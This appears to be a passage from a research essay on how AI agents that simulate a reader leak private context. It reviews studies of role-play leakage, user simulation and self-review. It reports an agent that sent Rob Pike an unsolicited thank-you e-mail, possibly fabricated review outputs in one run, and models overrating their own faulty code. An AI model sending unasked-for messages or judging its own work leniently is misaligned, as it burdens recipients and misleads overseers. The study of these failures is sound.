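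Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reproduces the e-mail and Pike's reply on the social network Bluesky. Pike cursed the people responsible for spending trillions on equipment and "blowing up society" while their machines thanked him for striving for simpler software. He clearly understood that a machine was thanking him and why, so the formula for misreadings doesn't apply here. Abbaschian likewise doesn't call it a misunderstanding when somebody understands a message and then rejects it.

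The formula can still describe the failure if we replace the intended reading with an intended reaction, such as "Pike is pleased". A simulated Pike with access to the agent's session would have seen a goal about kindness and a careful search for things to praise, while the real Pike saw an unsolicited e-mail from a machine. The simulated Pike would plausibly have been friendlier, but a simulation without the goal might also have been too friendly if the model generally expects people to enjoy praise. A co-creator of AI Village told Willison that some recipients had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted, so people can misjudge reactions too.

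There is no sign that the agent made any prediction. Its log, which Willison extracted from the project's website, records how it found Pike's address, typed the e-mail and checked that the number of sent messages had risen from 58 to 59. The log contains nothing about how Pike might feel about receiving the e-mail. The incident is therefore not evidence of context error, although people could easily cite it as such. The e-mail would have passed a check on whether Pike would understand it. AI Village responded by telling the agents not to send unsolicited e-mails.

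### Messages that nobody writes

In all these cases, the drafter has already written something. Private knowledge can also affect whether it writes at all. Banerjee, Davis and Gondhi (2026) use an economic model in *Information Provision and the Curse of Knowledge* to show that such knowledge can make writing more or less likely.

In their model, a founder wants an investor to finance a project. Only the founder knows x, which might be the quality of the team. Neither of them knows θ, which might be future demand. The founder can pay for a report that reveals the sum x + θ but not the two parts. The founder also has the curse of knowledge, and wrongly believes that the investor knows x with probability w. The founder's forecast of the investor's belief is therefore a weighted average, a formula that goes back to Camerer and colleagues:

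forecast = (1 − w) × (belief without x) + w × (belief with x)

If w is 0, the founder forecasts correctly, and as w approaches 1, the founder increasingly assumes that the investor knows everything the founder knows. The same formula gives a rough measure of the curse in the experiments on people. For the bank employees, w is about 0.28, which is the gap in their predictions divided by the gap in their own readings.

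If the project's return depends only on x, the curse is about the report's content. The founder thinks the investor may already know it, so paying for the report seems less worthwhile. Suppose the report costs 0.2 in the model's units and x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. A founder without the curse pays for the report whenever x is at least 0.2, which is 40% of the time. With w at 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.4, the founder pays only 30% of the time, and both the founder and the investor end up worse off.

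If the return depends only on θ, the investor wants to know θ but needs x as context to work it out exactly from the report. Under the curse, the founder overestimates how much the investor will learn from the report and so overvalues it. With w at 0.5, the founder pays for the report 63% of the time, compared with 45% without the curse at the same cost. The investor gains, because even a report that is hard to interpret is better than none. The founder loses, because the extra reports cost more than they bring in.

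"The old exports" is a problem of context, since the agent assumes that the lead knows enough to interpret the phrase. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the investor knows x is missing and allows for it. The lead doesn't know that anything is missing, so the lead doesn't benefit as the investor does and would have been better off with no message.

The result about content should carry over better, and it exposes a gap in the procedure. Suppose the shared drive will be offline tonight. An agent that assumes the lead already knows this won't write a message about it, so a simulated reader will have no draft to check. The agent could still catch the omission by giving an isolated simulated lead the lead's background and asking what it plans to do tonight. If the answer is "upload this month's records to the shared drive", the agent should tell the real lead about the outage.

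## What happens when the simulator knows more than the person it plays

Few researchers have measured context error when a model simulates the reader of a message. In most experiments, the model plays a customer, a searcher or a game character while it has information that this person lacks. Researchers then look for leakage, which is any use of that information in what the simulated person says or does.

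### Scripts, private goals and mind readers

Early simulations of conversation often had a single model write both sides. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, argued that this made models look more socially capable than they were. They ran 90 social situations, such as haggling over an antique chair, in three ways, giving each of the two characters a goal and a detailed background. In the script condition, one model saw everything and wrote the whole conversation. In the private condition, two copies of the model each played one character and saw only that character's goal. The "mindreaders" condition also had two players, but each could see the other's goal and secrets.

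Each situation had five pairs of characters, which made 450 conversations for each model in each condition. The models playing the characters were GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, both long outdated. GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals, from 0 to 10. GPT-3.5's characters averaged 6.95 with private goals, 7.45 as mind readers and 8.44 in scripts. Mixtral's averaged 7.49, 8.30 and 8.40.

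A script differs from a private conversation because its writer knows everything and decides what both characters do. The mind readers matter because they had the knowledge without the control, which is roughly the position of a simulated support lead in the agent's own session. With Mixtral, knowledge alone produced 0.81 of the 0.91 points that separated scripts from private conversations. With GPT-3.5, it produced only 0.50 of 1.49. The share of the apparent skill that came from knowing too much therefore depended heavily on the model.

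The results also depended on the task. In one cooperative task, two strangers at a party each have a list of friends and try to find out whether they share one. Mind readers did about as well as scripts, and both did much better than players who saw only their own list. In a bargaining task, mind readers scored well below scripts even though they knew the other side's target price. The scripts, in which a single writer can simply have the buyer agree, ended in a sale 94% of the time. Players with private goals tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely, and reached a sale 30% of the time.

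Leakage is also visible in the scripts from the friends task. In one script, Donovan has five friends on his list, and as soon as the talk turns to friends he asks Benjamin about Jacob, the only name on both lists. Donovan knows nothing that would lead him to pick Jacob over the other four. Across the scripts, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way into the conversation on average, compared with 39% when the lists were private.

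We couldn't catch this by reading one conversation, because asking about Jacob is ordinary and one guess in five would be right anyway. Human raters found the scripts more natural than the private conversations. A simulated reader's answer can likewise look sensible when it depends on something the reader couldn't know.

Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripts and then gave it a private goal. After training, it closed a sale 93% of the time but hardly improved at finding shared friends. In one conversation it named Chris and then Demetrius, one guess at a time, as the scripts do. Such guesses worked there because the writer had both lists of friends, but the trained model had only one.

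GPT-4 scored the conversations for success, so some of the scripts' advantage could reflect its bias toward agreeable conversations. But earlier work had found that its scores tracked human ones well, and the early appearance of the friend's name doesn't depend on its scoring. The more important limit is that nobody told the mind readers to ignore what their characters couldn't know. The experiment shows that models use such information when they aren't told to ignore it, but it didn't test whether they can set it aside when they should.

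### Simulated customers and pupils

Developers now routinely test agents on simulated customers. In a larger study from the same research group, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and then 31 models play the same customers in 165 airline and shop tasks. The customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. A typical simulated customer opened with a full name, an e-mail address, an order number and a date, whereas a person might ask for help with "a return under Sarah".

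The people had read the same task instructions as the models, but the models revealed more of that information without being asked. In the terms of the previous section, this is model error, although it looks like leakage, and a new session wouldn't remove it. A prompt written to make one model behave more like the people in the study didn't remove it either. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the model's overall resemblance to them fell with the prompt from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

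Telling a model to answer like someone who knows less can fail. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 on reading-comprehension questions. The pupils got 69% right. The models were told to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might not always be correct, but they got between 95.6% and 98.5% right.

One remedy is to take the text away before the model answers. The model read the text once and wrote down at most four facts, then had to answer from those facts alone in a second prompt that left out the text. This cut the difference between GPT-5.4 and the pupils from 29 percentage points to 13, and the difference for a smaller Gemini model from 28.5 to 3. Keeping random facts worked about as well as keeping the most important ones, so the improvement came from having less information.

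When the model could see the question while it chose its facts, the remedy barely worked, even with the limit lowered from four facts to two. GPT-5.4 still beat the pupils by 27 points. Two facts are apparently enough for that if the model picks them with the answer in mind. This is a concern for an agent that picks the facts for a simulated reader's background while knowing what its message means.

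The four-fact version gave the models less information than the pupils, who had read the whole text, to offset the models' greater skill. As in the earlier case where context error and model error cancelled out, a better average doesn't mean that the simulation works for the right reasons. The difficulty of the questions correlated at 0.90 between two groups of real pupils, but only at 0.22 to 0.38 between the four-fact models and the pupils.

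### Knowledge that isn't in the context

A model simulating a person can also use what it learned in training. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, asked eight models to write the first search query of someone with only a short description of what they wanted to find out. In one case, a friend is worried about their health after visiting Britain during the mad cow outbreak. A person might type "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". One model's query mentioned prion disease and variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob, terms a searcher would be more likely to learn from the results.

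With a plain prompt, 33.5% of the models' queries contained at least one term that was prominent in the relevant documents but appeared in neither the description nor any query people wrote on the topic. Telling the models to avoid such terms lowered this to 20.7%. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because human annotators judged that only 45.5% of the flagged terms they checked would take research to know.

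None of the documents were in the context, so the terms came from the model's weights. Pasting the documents' ten most characteristic terms into the prompt made the problem worse, raising the share of such terms from 6.8% of the content in the plain queries to 10.2%.

Choosing among finished queries worked much better than instructing the model. A filter that chose from several hundred candidates per topic found one with no flagged terms for 99 of 100 topics. But the filter relied on a large collection of real people's queries, and an agent writing to one support lead has no such collection.

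Ma and colleagues also asked six models to judge which terms an ordinary person would know. People had said that some of the terms would require research, and the models classed between 16% and 32% of those as common knowledge. The models agreed with each other far more than with the people. An agent that describes a support lead's background could likewise overestimate how many technical terms the lead knows, without noticing.

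A simulated person may deny knowing something and still be influenced by it. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired obscure real products, ingredients and organisations with invented ones that had similar names, such as psyllium husk (a fibre supplement) and "Psyllyer humb". They told GPT and Gemini models to play people who had never heard of either, and to rate both from 1 to 7.

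The simulated people never claimed to know a real item when asked directly, in 96 questions to each of two models. Yet the five models in the rating experiment rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than their invented twins, and 72 of the 88 such items scored higher than their twins. Some of this difference may come from the names, since a real name may sound better than a made-up one.

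The results for items with a bad record suggest that more than the sound of a name is involved. When asked how safe a household chemical was, the models rated hazardous real chemicals 0.57 points below their twins, which suggests that knowledge of the facts leaked into the ratings. But when asked whether to buy from a company, they rated companies with a bad record 0.63 points above their twins, which suggests that mere familiarity leaked in.

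Lee and colleagues had no ratings from people who hadn't heard of the items, so they can't tell how far the simulated ratings were from real ones. The effect, a third of a point, is also small compared with the leaks described below. But it means that asking a simulated support lead "do you know about the test copies?" is a poor check, because the answer could be a convincing no while the copies still influence the prediction.

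### Rules and restrictions in current tests

People who build tests for agents handle this problem in different ways. In the mathematics tasks of *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), the simulated user receives the correct answer so that it can judge the agent's work, but is told never to reveal or hint at it. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) warns that models are hard to control in this role and that leaks can spoil a test, so its simulated user gives only minimal feedback and answers requests for more with fixed replies. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) makes what the simulated user reveals depend on how the agent behaves.

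*CARE* (2026), which tests customer-service agents, shows its simulated customer only the messages, cards and pages a real customer would see. A separate program holds the true state of the order, so the simulated customer can't help the agent by mentioning a result the agent hasn't looked up yet.

A rule is easier to add than a separate program, but it may not be enough. Xiao Zhang's *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* compares the two.

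### A scene and its twin

Zhang wrote 480 short scenes in which the model's context includes a fact that a character can't perceive. Each scene has two versions that differ only in the hidden fact. In one pair, a volunteer, Mira Sen, is present when her colleague Alex says something that the scene data marks as inaudible to her. Alex says that the glove is in the church in version A, and that the broom is in the stairwell in version B. A companion then asks Mira what she found out about the item and its location.

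In version A, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, replied that Mira had heard Alex mention the glove in the church, "though he wasn't speaking to me directly". In version B, it gave the same reply about the broom and the stairwell.

To score a pair, a program checks whether each reply mentions the object or place from its own version (the target) or from the other version (the foil):

net use = (share of replies that mention the target) − (share of replies that mention the foil)

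Both of Mira's replies name the target and neither names the foil, so net use for this pair is 1 − 0, or 100 percentage points. If the model had ignored Alex and guessed "try the church" both times, the guess would have matched the target in version A and the foil in version B. Each share would then be one half, and net use would be zero. The twin thus cancels out lucky guesses, which the position of Jacob's name in a script can't do.

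A program, rather than a model, judged whether a leak had occurred, and two checks supported its scoring. Human annotators agreed with the program on 773 of 782 replies, and when the researcher replaced the speech with noise, only 0.3% of replies contained the target.

### Models that know the limit and cross it

In the main experiment, 11 open-weight models played characters from a role-playing game. Someone nearby spoke either in a language the character didn't know or in English the character couldn't hear, and a companion asked about it. Net use was 67 points for the unknown languages and 72 for the inaudible English, and no model scored below 45 on either.

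Most of the models correctly judged whether the character could hear or understand the speech when Zhang asked them in separate sessions. When the speech was in a language the character didn't know, ten of the 11 models were right in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes they got right, net use was 68 points, no lower than overall. Two models often misread the marker for inaudible speech, which explains some of their leaks but not the other models'. Some replies state that the character can't understand the speech and still use its content. In one, the character says, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying," and then mentions the parking lot where the envelope is.

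Net use also depended on the companion's question. It was highest, at 82 points, when the companion asked what the people had said, which easily prompts a leak. It was still 53 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50 when the companion asked what to do next.

This last question comes closest to asking what the support lead will do. In a related test, four of the models had to choose which of two places a character would search. Moving the hidden object from one place to the other raised the share of characters who searched the new place by 49 to 63 percentage points. A character can therefore act on a hidden fact without stating it.

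A second set of scenes with invented characters extended the result to hidden actions (61 points) and private messages (72 points). The private messages are the closest equivalent to an agent's own notes, which the support lead never sees. Net use of the fact was still between 51 and 71 points after four unrelated exchanges.

Zhang suggests that the models learned this from fiction. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe what a character failed to notice, so a model that continues a scene may slip into the author's point of view. Models that wrote the character's line openly as the scene's author leaked almost as much as models that played the character (76 and 81 points against 82 and 87), which supports this explanation. The explanation would also connect the leaks to the 2024 scripts of Zhou and colleagues, where one author did know everything. The evidence is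 only suggestive, since it comes from what the models wrote, which doesn't show how they arrived at it.

### The newer proprietary models

These results are a reason not to simulate a reader in the drafter's own session with some models, but not with all of them. Five of the six proprietary models in the study, all from 2026, rarely leaked. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never went above 1 point in the four main conditions, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached at most 5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9. All five used the fact in about 99% of replies when the character could perceive it, so they weren't avoiding leaks by always leaving the fact out.

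Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, at 26.0 points in the condition where the scene only listed the languages the character knew. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high reduced this to 3.0 points, and the model still used every fact the character could understand. The other proprietary models ran at their lowest available reasoning setting, so an agent that reasons at length before answering may do better than these figures suggest.

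Size alone doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, leaked as much as the small ones (71 and 78 points). Within the Qwen3.5 family, net use rose from 14 points in the smallest model to 83 in the 9-billion-parameter one.

Good behaviour in one prompt may also disappear in another. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, had a net use of unheard speech of 0 in the second set of scenes but 51 in the first. To find out why, Zhang moved features of the first prompt into the second, one at a time. Changing only the layout of the scene data raised Gemma's net use from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 on a fresh set of scenes. The layout mattered little for Qwen3.8-27B, but a different description of the character raised its net use from 9 to 68.

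Four of the proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point even when all the features changed together. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. The rate at which characters used facts they could perceive stayed high throughout, at least among the open-weight models, so the new formats hadn't made the characters more talkative in general.

A developer who tests a simulated reader on a few tidy examples therefore learns little about how it will behave after six hours of commands, file listings and half-finished notes. These two formats resemble each other more than either resembles such a session.

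### Comparing the remedies

Zhang tried several ways to stop the leaks. The most obvious, a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand, lowered net use by about 20 points from a starting level above 80. A more specific sentence worked better in the language scenes. Saying that the character doesn't speak Japanese, for example, lowered net use by 33 points compared with leaving Japanese out of the list of languages, but six of the 11 models still leaked between 39 and 69 points.

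People correct their first impression further when they aren't rushed, and more reasoning could in principle help models in the same way. It helped Claude Sonnet 5.5, but not most of the open-weight models. Across seven of them, reasoning left net use unchanged for unknown languages and lowered it by 8.5 points for unheard speech. Nearly all of that drop came from Qwen3.8-27B, which went from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse with reasoning, going from 63 to 89 points for unknown languages. Its reasoning included the fact that two people were gossiping in a language the character didn't understand, but its reply still gave the wallet's location.

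Asking the model to list what the character can perceive, and then to answer from that list, reduced leakage by 64.7% on average and hardly affected its use of facts the character was allowed to use. Four models kept the hidden fact out of their lists and then leaked almost nothing. But GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden fact in 91% of its lists in cases where the character didn't know the language, and six models often listed speech the character hadn't heard. A simple program can check the list and reject the answer if, for example, a simulated support lead lists "this morning's test copies" among the things it knows about.

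In self-filtering, the model rewrites the scene from the character's point of view before it answers. In a related method, a program that has information about what the character can perceive rewrites the scene instead, replacing each hidden event with whatever the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away".

The table compares three of these methods with the original prompt for six open-weight models on the same 48 scenes. Each cell gives net use in points, followed by the percentage of replies that used the fact when the character could perceive it.

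| Method | Unheard speech | Unknown language | Hidden action | Private message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene, hidden fact marked | 57 / 90% | 31 / 92% | 46 / 79% | 57 / 94% |
| Same, plus a stated rule | 34 / 93% | 32 / 96% | 27 / 97% | 31 / 97% |
| Model filters the scene itself | 48 / 94% | 2 / 63% | 22 / 82% | 5 / 53% |
| Program builds the character's view | 0 / 89% | 0 / 88% | 0 / 81% | 0 / 91% |

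Self-filtering nearly stopped the leaks of foreign speech and private messages, but it also removed much of what the character did know. Qwen3.8-27B reduced a Japanese sentence to "Casey says something in Japanese" even for characters who spoke Japanese. A simulated support lead filtered this way might forget the yearly archive and so miss the one misreading that matters. It could also object to messages that the real lead would understand at once, and the agent would waste time rewriting them.

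Giving the models only the character's view reduced leakage to zero in every column, down from 61 points across all 11 open-weight models. The hidden fact also no longer affected where characters searched. In one sense this was bound to happen, since the models never received the hidden facts, which were too arbitrary to guess. The more useful finding is that the models' use of permitted facts changed by less than one point overall.

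Replacing the hidden event with the character's view of it also worked better than deleting it. When the program deleted the event, characters mentioned the part they could have observed in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% when the program replaced it. The support lead may not know what the agent did this morning but may well have noticed new files on the shared drive, and a simulated lead who hasn't noticed them is also unrealistic.

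All of this depends on a correct record of who perceived what. A game has one because the program running it tracks where everyone is. An agent's only record of what the support lead has perceived is the messages the agent has sent.

### From speaking in a scene to reading a message

The characters in these scenes talk and occasionally search. They don't interpret ambiguous messages, and nobody asks the model to predict how they would. Simulating a reader could therefore be harder or easier than playing these characters.

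Simulating the support lead could be harder than playing Mira Sen, because Mira can always safely answer that she didn't hear. A model playing her gets a perfect score if it keeps quiet about the glove. A model simulating the support lead must keep quiet about the test copies, and must also think of the yearly archive and take the message to mean that. The scenes are also short, and each hides a single fact that is marked as hidden, whereas nothing in an agent's session marks the test copies as something the lead has never heard of.

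Predicting what a reader will do could be easier than playing the reader, because a prediction can be phrased as a question about somebody else, such as "which files will the support lead delete?" Models did well when Zhang asked them similar questions about what a character could hear. But that advantage may not extend to predicting behaviour. In earlier work that Zhang cites, Gu and colleagues found that models could say what a story character knew and still mispredict what the character would do.

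The good results for proprietary models are also narrow, because these models answered only the question about what the speakers had said. They never had to say what to do next or choose where to search, so we don't know whether the test copies would affect how they interpret "the old exports" in those tasks.

The test suggested earlier could settle this. In it, two sessions use the phrase for different files, and a simulated lead says which to delete. The result could be scored by net use. If 90 of 100 simulated leads named the agent's own files in each session, and none named the files from the other session, net use would be 90 points. Leads who named the yearly archive would count towards neither share.

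A score of zero would show that the agent's private meaning had no influence on the answers, but the answers could still be wrong. The study didn't use real people to play Mira Sen or any other character, because the scene data already fixed what each character could know. No such data fixes how a support lead would understand "the old exports", so somebody has to show the message to support leads to find out.

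## Reviewing a draft in a fresh session, with and without the request behind it

Researchers have tested context isolation most directly on a related task, in which a model looks for mistakes in its own draft, either in the session that wrote it or in a fresh one. Looking for mistakes is different from predicting what a support lead will do, but an agent checking "the old exports" has to choose between the same two kinds of session.

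The closest studies are Song's *Cross-Context Review*, which first appeared in March 2026, and its follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which used reviewer models from other developers.

### Four reviews of the same drafts

Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 drafts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each draft, 150 in all. For example, a function that counts working days included Saturdays, and a script about a protocol said that OpenAI had created it, when Anthropic had.

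Claude then reviewed each draft in four ways. The first review took place in the drafting session, where Claude could see the whole conversation, including the request. For the repeated review, Claude reviewed the draft again in the same session, with an instruction to concentrate on points it hadn't raised before. The other two reviews took place in new sessions, one with the request and the draft, and one with only the draft.

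A program counted a finding as correct if it matched a planted error closely enough in location and wording. Precision is the share of findings that are correct, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a draft has five errors and a review reports four findings, one of them correct, the review has a precision of 25%, a recall of 20% and an F1 of 22%. The table gives the average F1 for each of three runs, in percent.

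| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, draft alone | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 28.6 |
| Drafting session | 25.7 | 28.6 | excluded | 27.1 |
| New session, request and draft | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 |
| Drafting session, repeated review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 |

These scores are low, partly because pointing out a real flaw that nobody planted lowers a reviewer's precision. The draft-only session scored 1.5 points higher than the drafting session, entirely because of its higher precision (31.5% against 26.2%). The drafting session found slightly more of the planted errors (28.3% against 27.1%).

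For an agent about to send a risky message, recall matters more than precision, because a missed misreading does more harm than a needless rewrite. A fresh session alone didn't help, since the one that included the request scored lower than the drafting session.

### Why the first version claimed more

In the first version of *Cross-Context Review*, Song reported that the draft-only session clearly beat all three alternatives and that the ranking held in every run. The tests behind this used only run 1, the one run where the draft-only session came first. In run 2 the drafting session beat it, and in run 3 it came last of the three reviews that still have a score.

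The drafting session has no score for run 3 because Song later excluded it. An audit found that 92% of the error descriptions in that run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they may not be genuine model output. Excluding the run raised the drafting session's average from 24.5% to 27.1%.

Song then repeated the tests with every usable run. The draft-only session still clearly beats the repeated review (p = 0.004, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two reviews were equally good). It doesn't clearly beat the new session with the request (p = 0.057) or the single review in the drafting session (p = 0.26). With the suspect run included, all three p-values would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. So the claim that a fresh draft-only session beats the drafting session depends on 30 reviews that may not be real.

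Song calls the remaining Claude reviews unverified, which seems fair. The program that ran them copied the findings into files without keeping the original answers, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp. Nobody recorded the exact prompts. The reviewers were Claude Code helper sessions, so project notes or files could have reached a "draft-only" session. In run 1, Claude also wrote 20 of the 30 draft-only reviews in English and most of the other reviews in Korean, which complicates the comparison. English may help the model reason, but the scoring program compares findings with Korean descriptions and may give English findings too little credit.

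Even the clear win over the repeated review is weak evidence about the effect of isolation, because a model that concentrates on new points in a repeated review may leave out errors it has already found. A second review can also lower F1 in fresh sessions. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) had Claude review the same 30 drafts once or twice. One draft-only review had an F1 of 37.6%, while the pooled findings of two independent ones had an F1 of 26.3%.

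Song attributes the drop to pressure on the reviewer to find something new, but that can't be the reason here, because the second reviewer didn't know there had been a first. A simpler explanation is that two reviews find many of the same planted errors but raise different false alarms, so pooling them adds more false alarms than real errors. Recall still rose from 53% to 62%, and an agent worried about its company's archive might accept a few more false alarms for that.

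The single draft-only review had an F1 of 37.6% here and 28.6% in the original study. Song attributes the increase to the scoring program, which had become better at matching Korean words with different endings, rather than to better reviews. Rescoring the old reviews gave figures similar to the new ones. This change therefore moved F1 by nine points, more than the seven points between the best and worst of the four original reviews.

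### Withholding only the request

The drafting session contains both the conversation and the request, so comparing it with a draft-only session can't separate their effects. The follow-up isolates the effect of the request better. Song gave the drafts to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without the original request. None of these models saw the drafting conversation. The table also includes Claude's two new-session reviews for comparison. All figures are percentages.

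| Reviewer | F1 with request | F1 without | Recall with request | Recall without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3 | 32.1 | 38.4 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 23.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8 | 28.6 | 21.8 | 27.1 |

Withholding the request raised F1 by 2.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and lowered it by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test whether these changes could be due to chance. The scores also leave out 14 sessions that crashed or returned unreadable output, eight of which were Flash reviews without the request. If we count those sessions as reviews that found nothing, Flash's gain falls to 0.9 points and GPT-5.4's loss becomes a gain of 0.9.

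Recall is more consistent, with all four models finding more planted errors without the request, even if the failed sessions count as empty reviews. This is the best hint in Song's work that a rationale can hinder a reviewer, perhaps because a reviewer who knows the request mostly checks whether the draft fulfils it. The gains are small, though, at 1.4 to 5.3 points, and come from only 30 drafts.

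The requests in these studies also revealed much less than an agent's rationale would. A reviewer who reads "Write a function that counts working days" learns what the code is for but not where the mistake is, whereas a reviewer who reads the reasons behind "the old exports" learns what the phrase means. Withholding the rationale could therefore matter more for messages than withholding the request did for these drafts.

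Adding a different reviewer helped more clearly than withholding the request did. In run 1, one draft-only review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, against 42.7% for two draft-only reviews by Claude (p = 0.006). But the mixed pair didn't clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different reviewers. Run 1 also had the highest figures for both mixed pairs and Claude pairs. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%.

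### Planted errors and misread messages

Each draft contained one error of each of five types. *Cross-Context Review* defines one type, CTXT, as a problem with the environment, and the prompt has the reviewer check whether the draft would work where people will use it. Scores on CTXT are therefore not evidence about readers who lack the drafter's context. The type is easy to misunderstand because the follow-up describes it as "missing context handling", which sounds like a message that leaves out something its reader needs to know.

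The relevant error type is RCVR, which the original study defines as "reader misinterpretation". The follow-up calls it "recoverability gaps", although its prompt still includes the question of whether a reader could misunderstand anything. The draft-only session found 19% of these errors, the drafting session 18%, the new session with the request 14% and the repeated review 12%.

The draft-only session did not do noticeably better on these errors, although it should have if the curse of knowledge had made unclear passages look clear to the session that wrote them. But the numbers are too small to rule out a difference. Each draft had only one such error, so 19% means about 17 hits in 90 reviews and 18% about 11 in 60. Results varied much more between reviewer models than between sessions. Reviews by GPT-5.4 and the two Gemini models found between 7% and 38% of these errors, depending on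 the model and whether it saw the request.

A deeper problem with planted errors is that nothing in the drafting conversation makes them look right. The agent's own session makes "the old exports" look clear, but Song's errors came from separate sessions. The session that wrote the script about Anthropic's protocol may even have been better placed to notice that the script now named OpenAI. We therefore shouldn't expect removing the drafting conversation to help much with such errors.

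The model that planted the errors in these drafts also decided what a reader might misunderstand, and no real reader had misread them. A closer test would use passages that a drafter had made ambiguous without noticing, and would compare the reviews with how real readers understood those passages.

### Errors that models overlook in their own text

The first version of *Cross-Context Review* partly attributed the advantage of a new session to a "self-correction blind spot", which Tsui (2025) had measured in *Self-Correction Bench*. Tsui put the same wrong statement either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. In one example, where the question was what 1 + 1 is, the model corrected "The answer is 3" when the user had written it, but not when the model's own answer already began with it.

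The blind spot compares how often a model still reaches the right answer in the two cases:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the error is in its own answer) / (success rate when the error is in the user's message)

A model that succeeds 28% of the time after an error presented as its own, and 80% of the time after one presented as the user's, has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that don't reason before answering. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and small or negative for models trained to reason first. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot without a new session.

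Tsui warns that 64.5% isn't an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in practice, because the models hadn't made these errors. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if someone else had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A fresh session would presumably miss most of these mistakes too, which makes them closer to model error than to context error.

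A newer study, *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), confirms the basic pattern. Chen, Su and colleagues took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning, repeated it word for word in a user's message, a tool's output or a memory note, and then asked the model to check its reasoning. They tested 12 combinations of model and task. In ten, the most effective placement raised the rate at which the model named and rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. The models in the other two already rejected most of the wrong claims, so they had less room to improve.

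Final answers hardly changed, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. Chen and colleagues also chose tasks where the model had failed to correct the claim unprompted, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. Warnings were again less effective than changing where the claim appeared. One model rejected 70% of the wrong claims when they appeared as memory notes, but only 16.7% when asked to check its reasoning and 3.3% when told that its earlier thoughts might contain errors.

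The blind spot is easy to confuse with the curse of knowledge because a new session could reduce both. But Tsui and Chen and colleagues changed only where the error seemed to come from, and the model had the same facts either way. If an agent copied "The old exports are safe to delete now" into a user's message in its own session, it might treat the sentence more critically, but the test copies would still be in its context, so it would still know what the sentence meant.

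### Judging code in the conversation that produced it

Outside Song's work, the best evidence for fresh sessions is *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026). Models wrote patches (changes to a program's code) for real bug reports, then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The errors were the models' own, and the software's tests showed which patches worked without anyone having to judge them.

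When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new session, it rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen faulty one about 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when it gave the rating in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote the patch and the rating in one answer. Most of the drop came from rating faulty patches too highly, which would let through a lot of bad code over many patches.

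The drop depended on which model had actually written the patch. Khullar and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4 patches written by GPT-5, presented as Claude's own earlier answers, and Claude still ranked the pairs correctly 99% of the time. Telling a model that it had written something had little effect by itself.

This is good evidence that a model should judge its own code in a new session. It is weaker evidence about private knowledge, because the new session still included the report of the bug that the patch was meant to fix. As in Tsui's experiment, whether the text was presented as the model's own seems to have mattered more than any fact a reader would lack. Each conversation was also short and covered only one patch, so the results don't show what happens after hours of work, when the model knows far more that a reader doesn't.

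Khullar and colleagues warn, based on the results with Claude, that developers often test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples from other models or from people, and that a reviewer biased only towards its own work will pass such a test. The same could happen with a simulated reader if a developer tests it on old messages written by the company's staff, finds no problem, and then lets it check messages that the agent has just written.

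## What to withhold from a simulated reader and what to tell it

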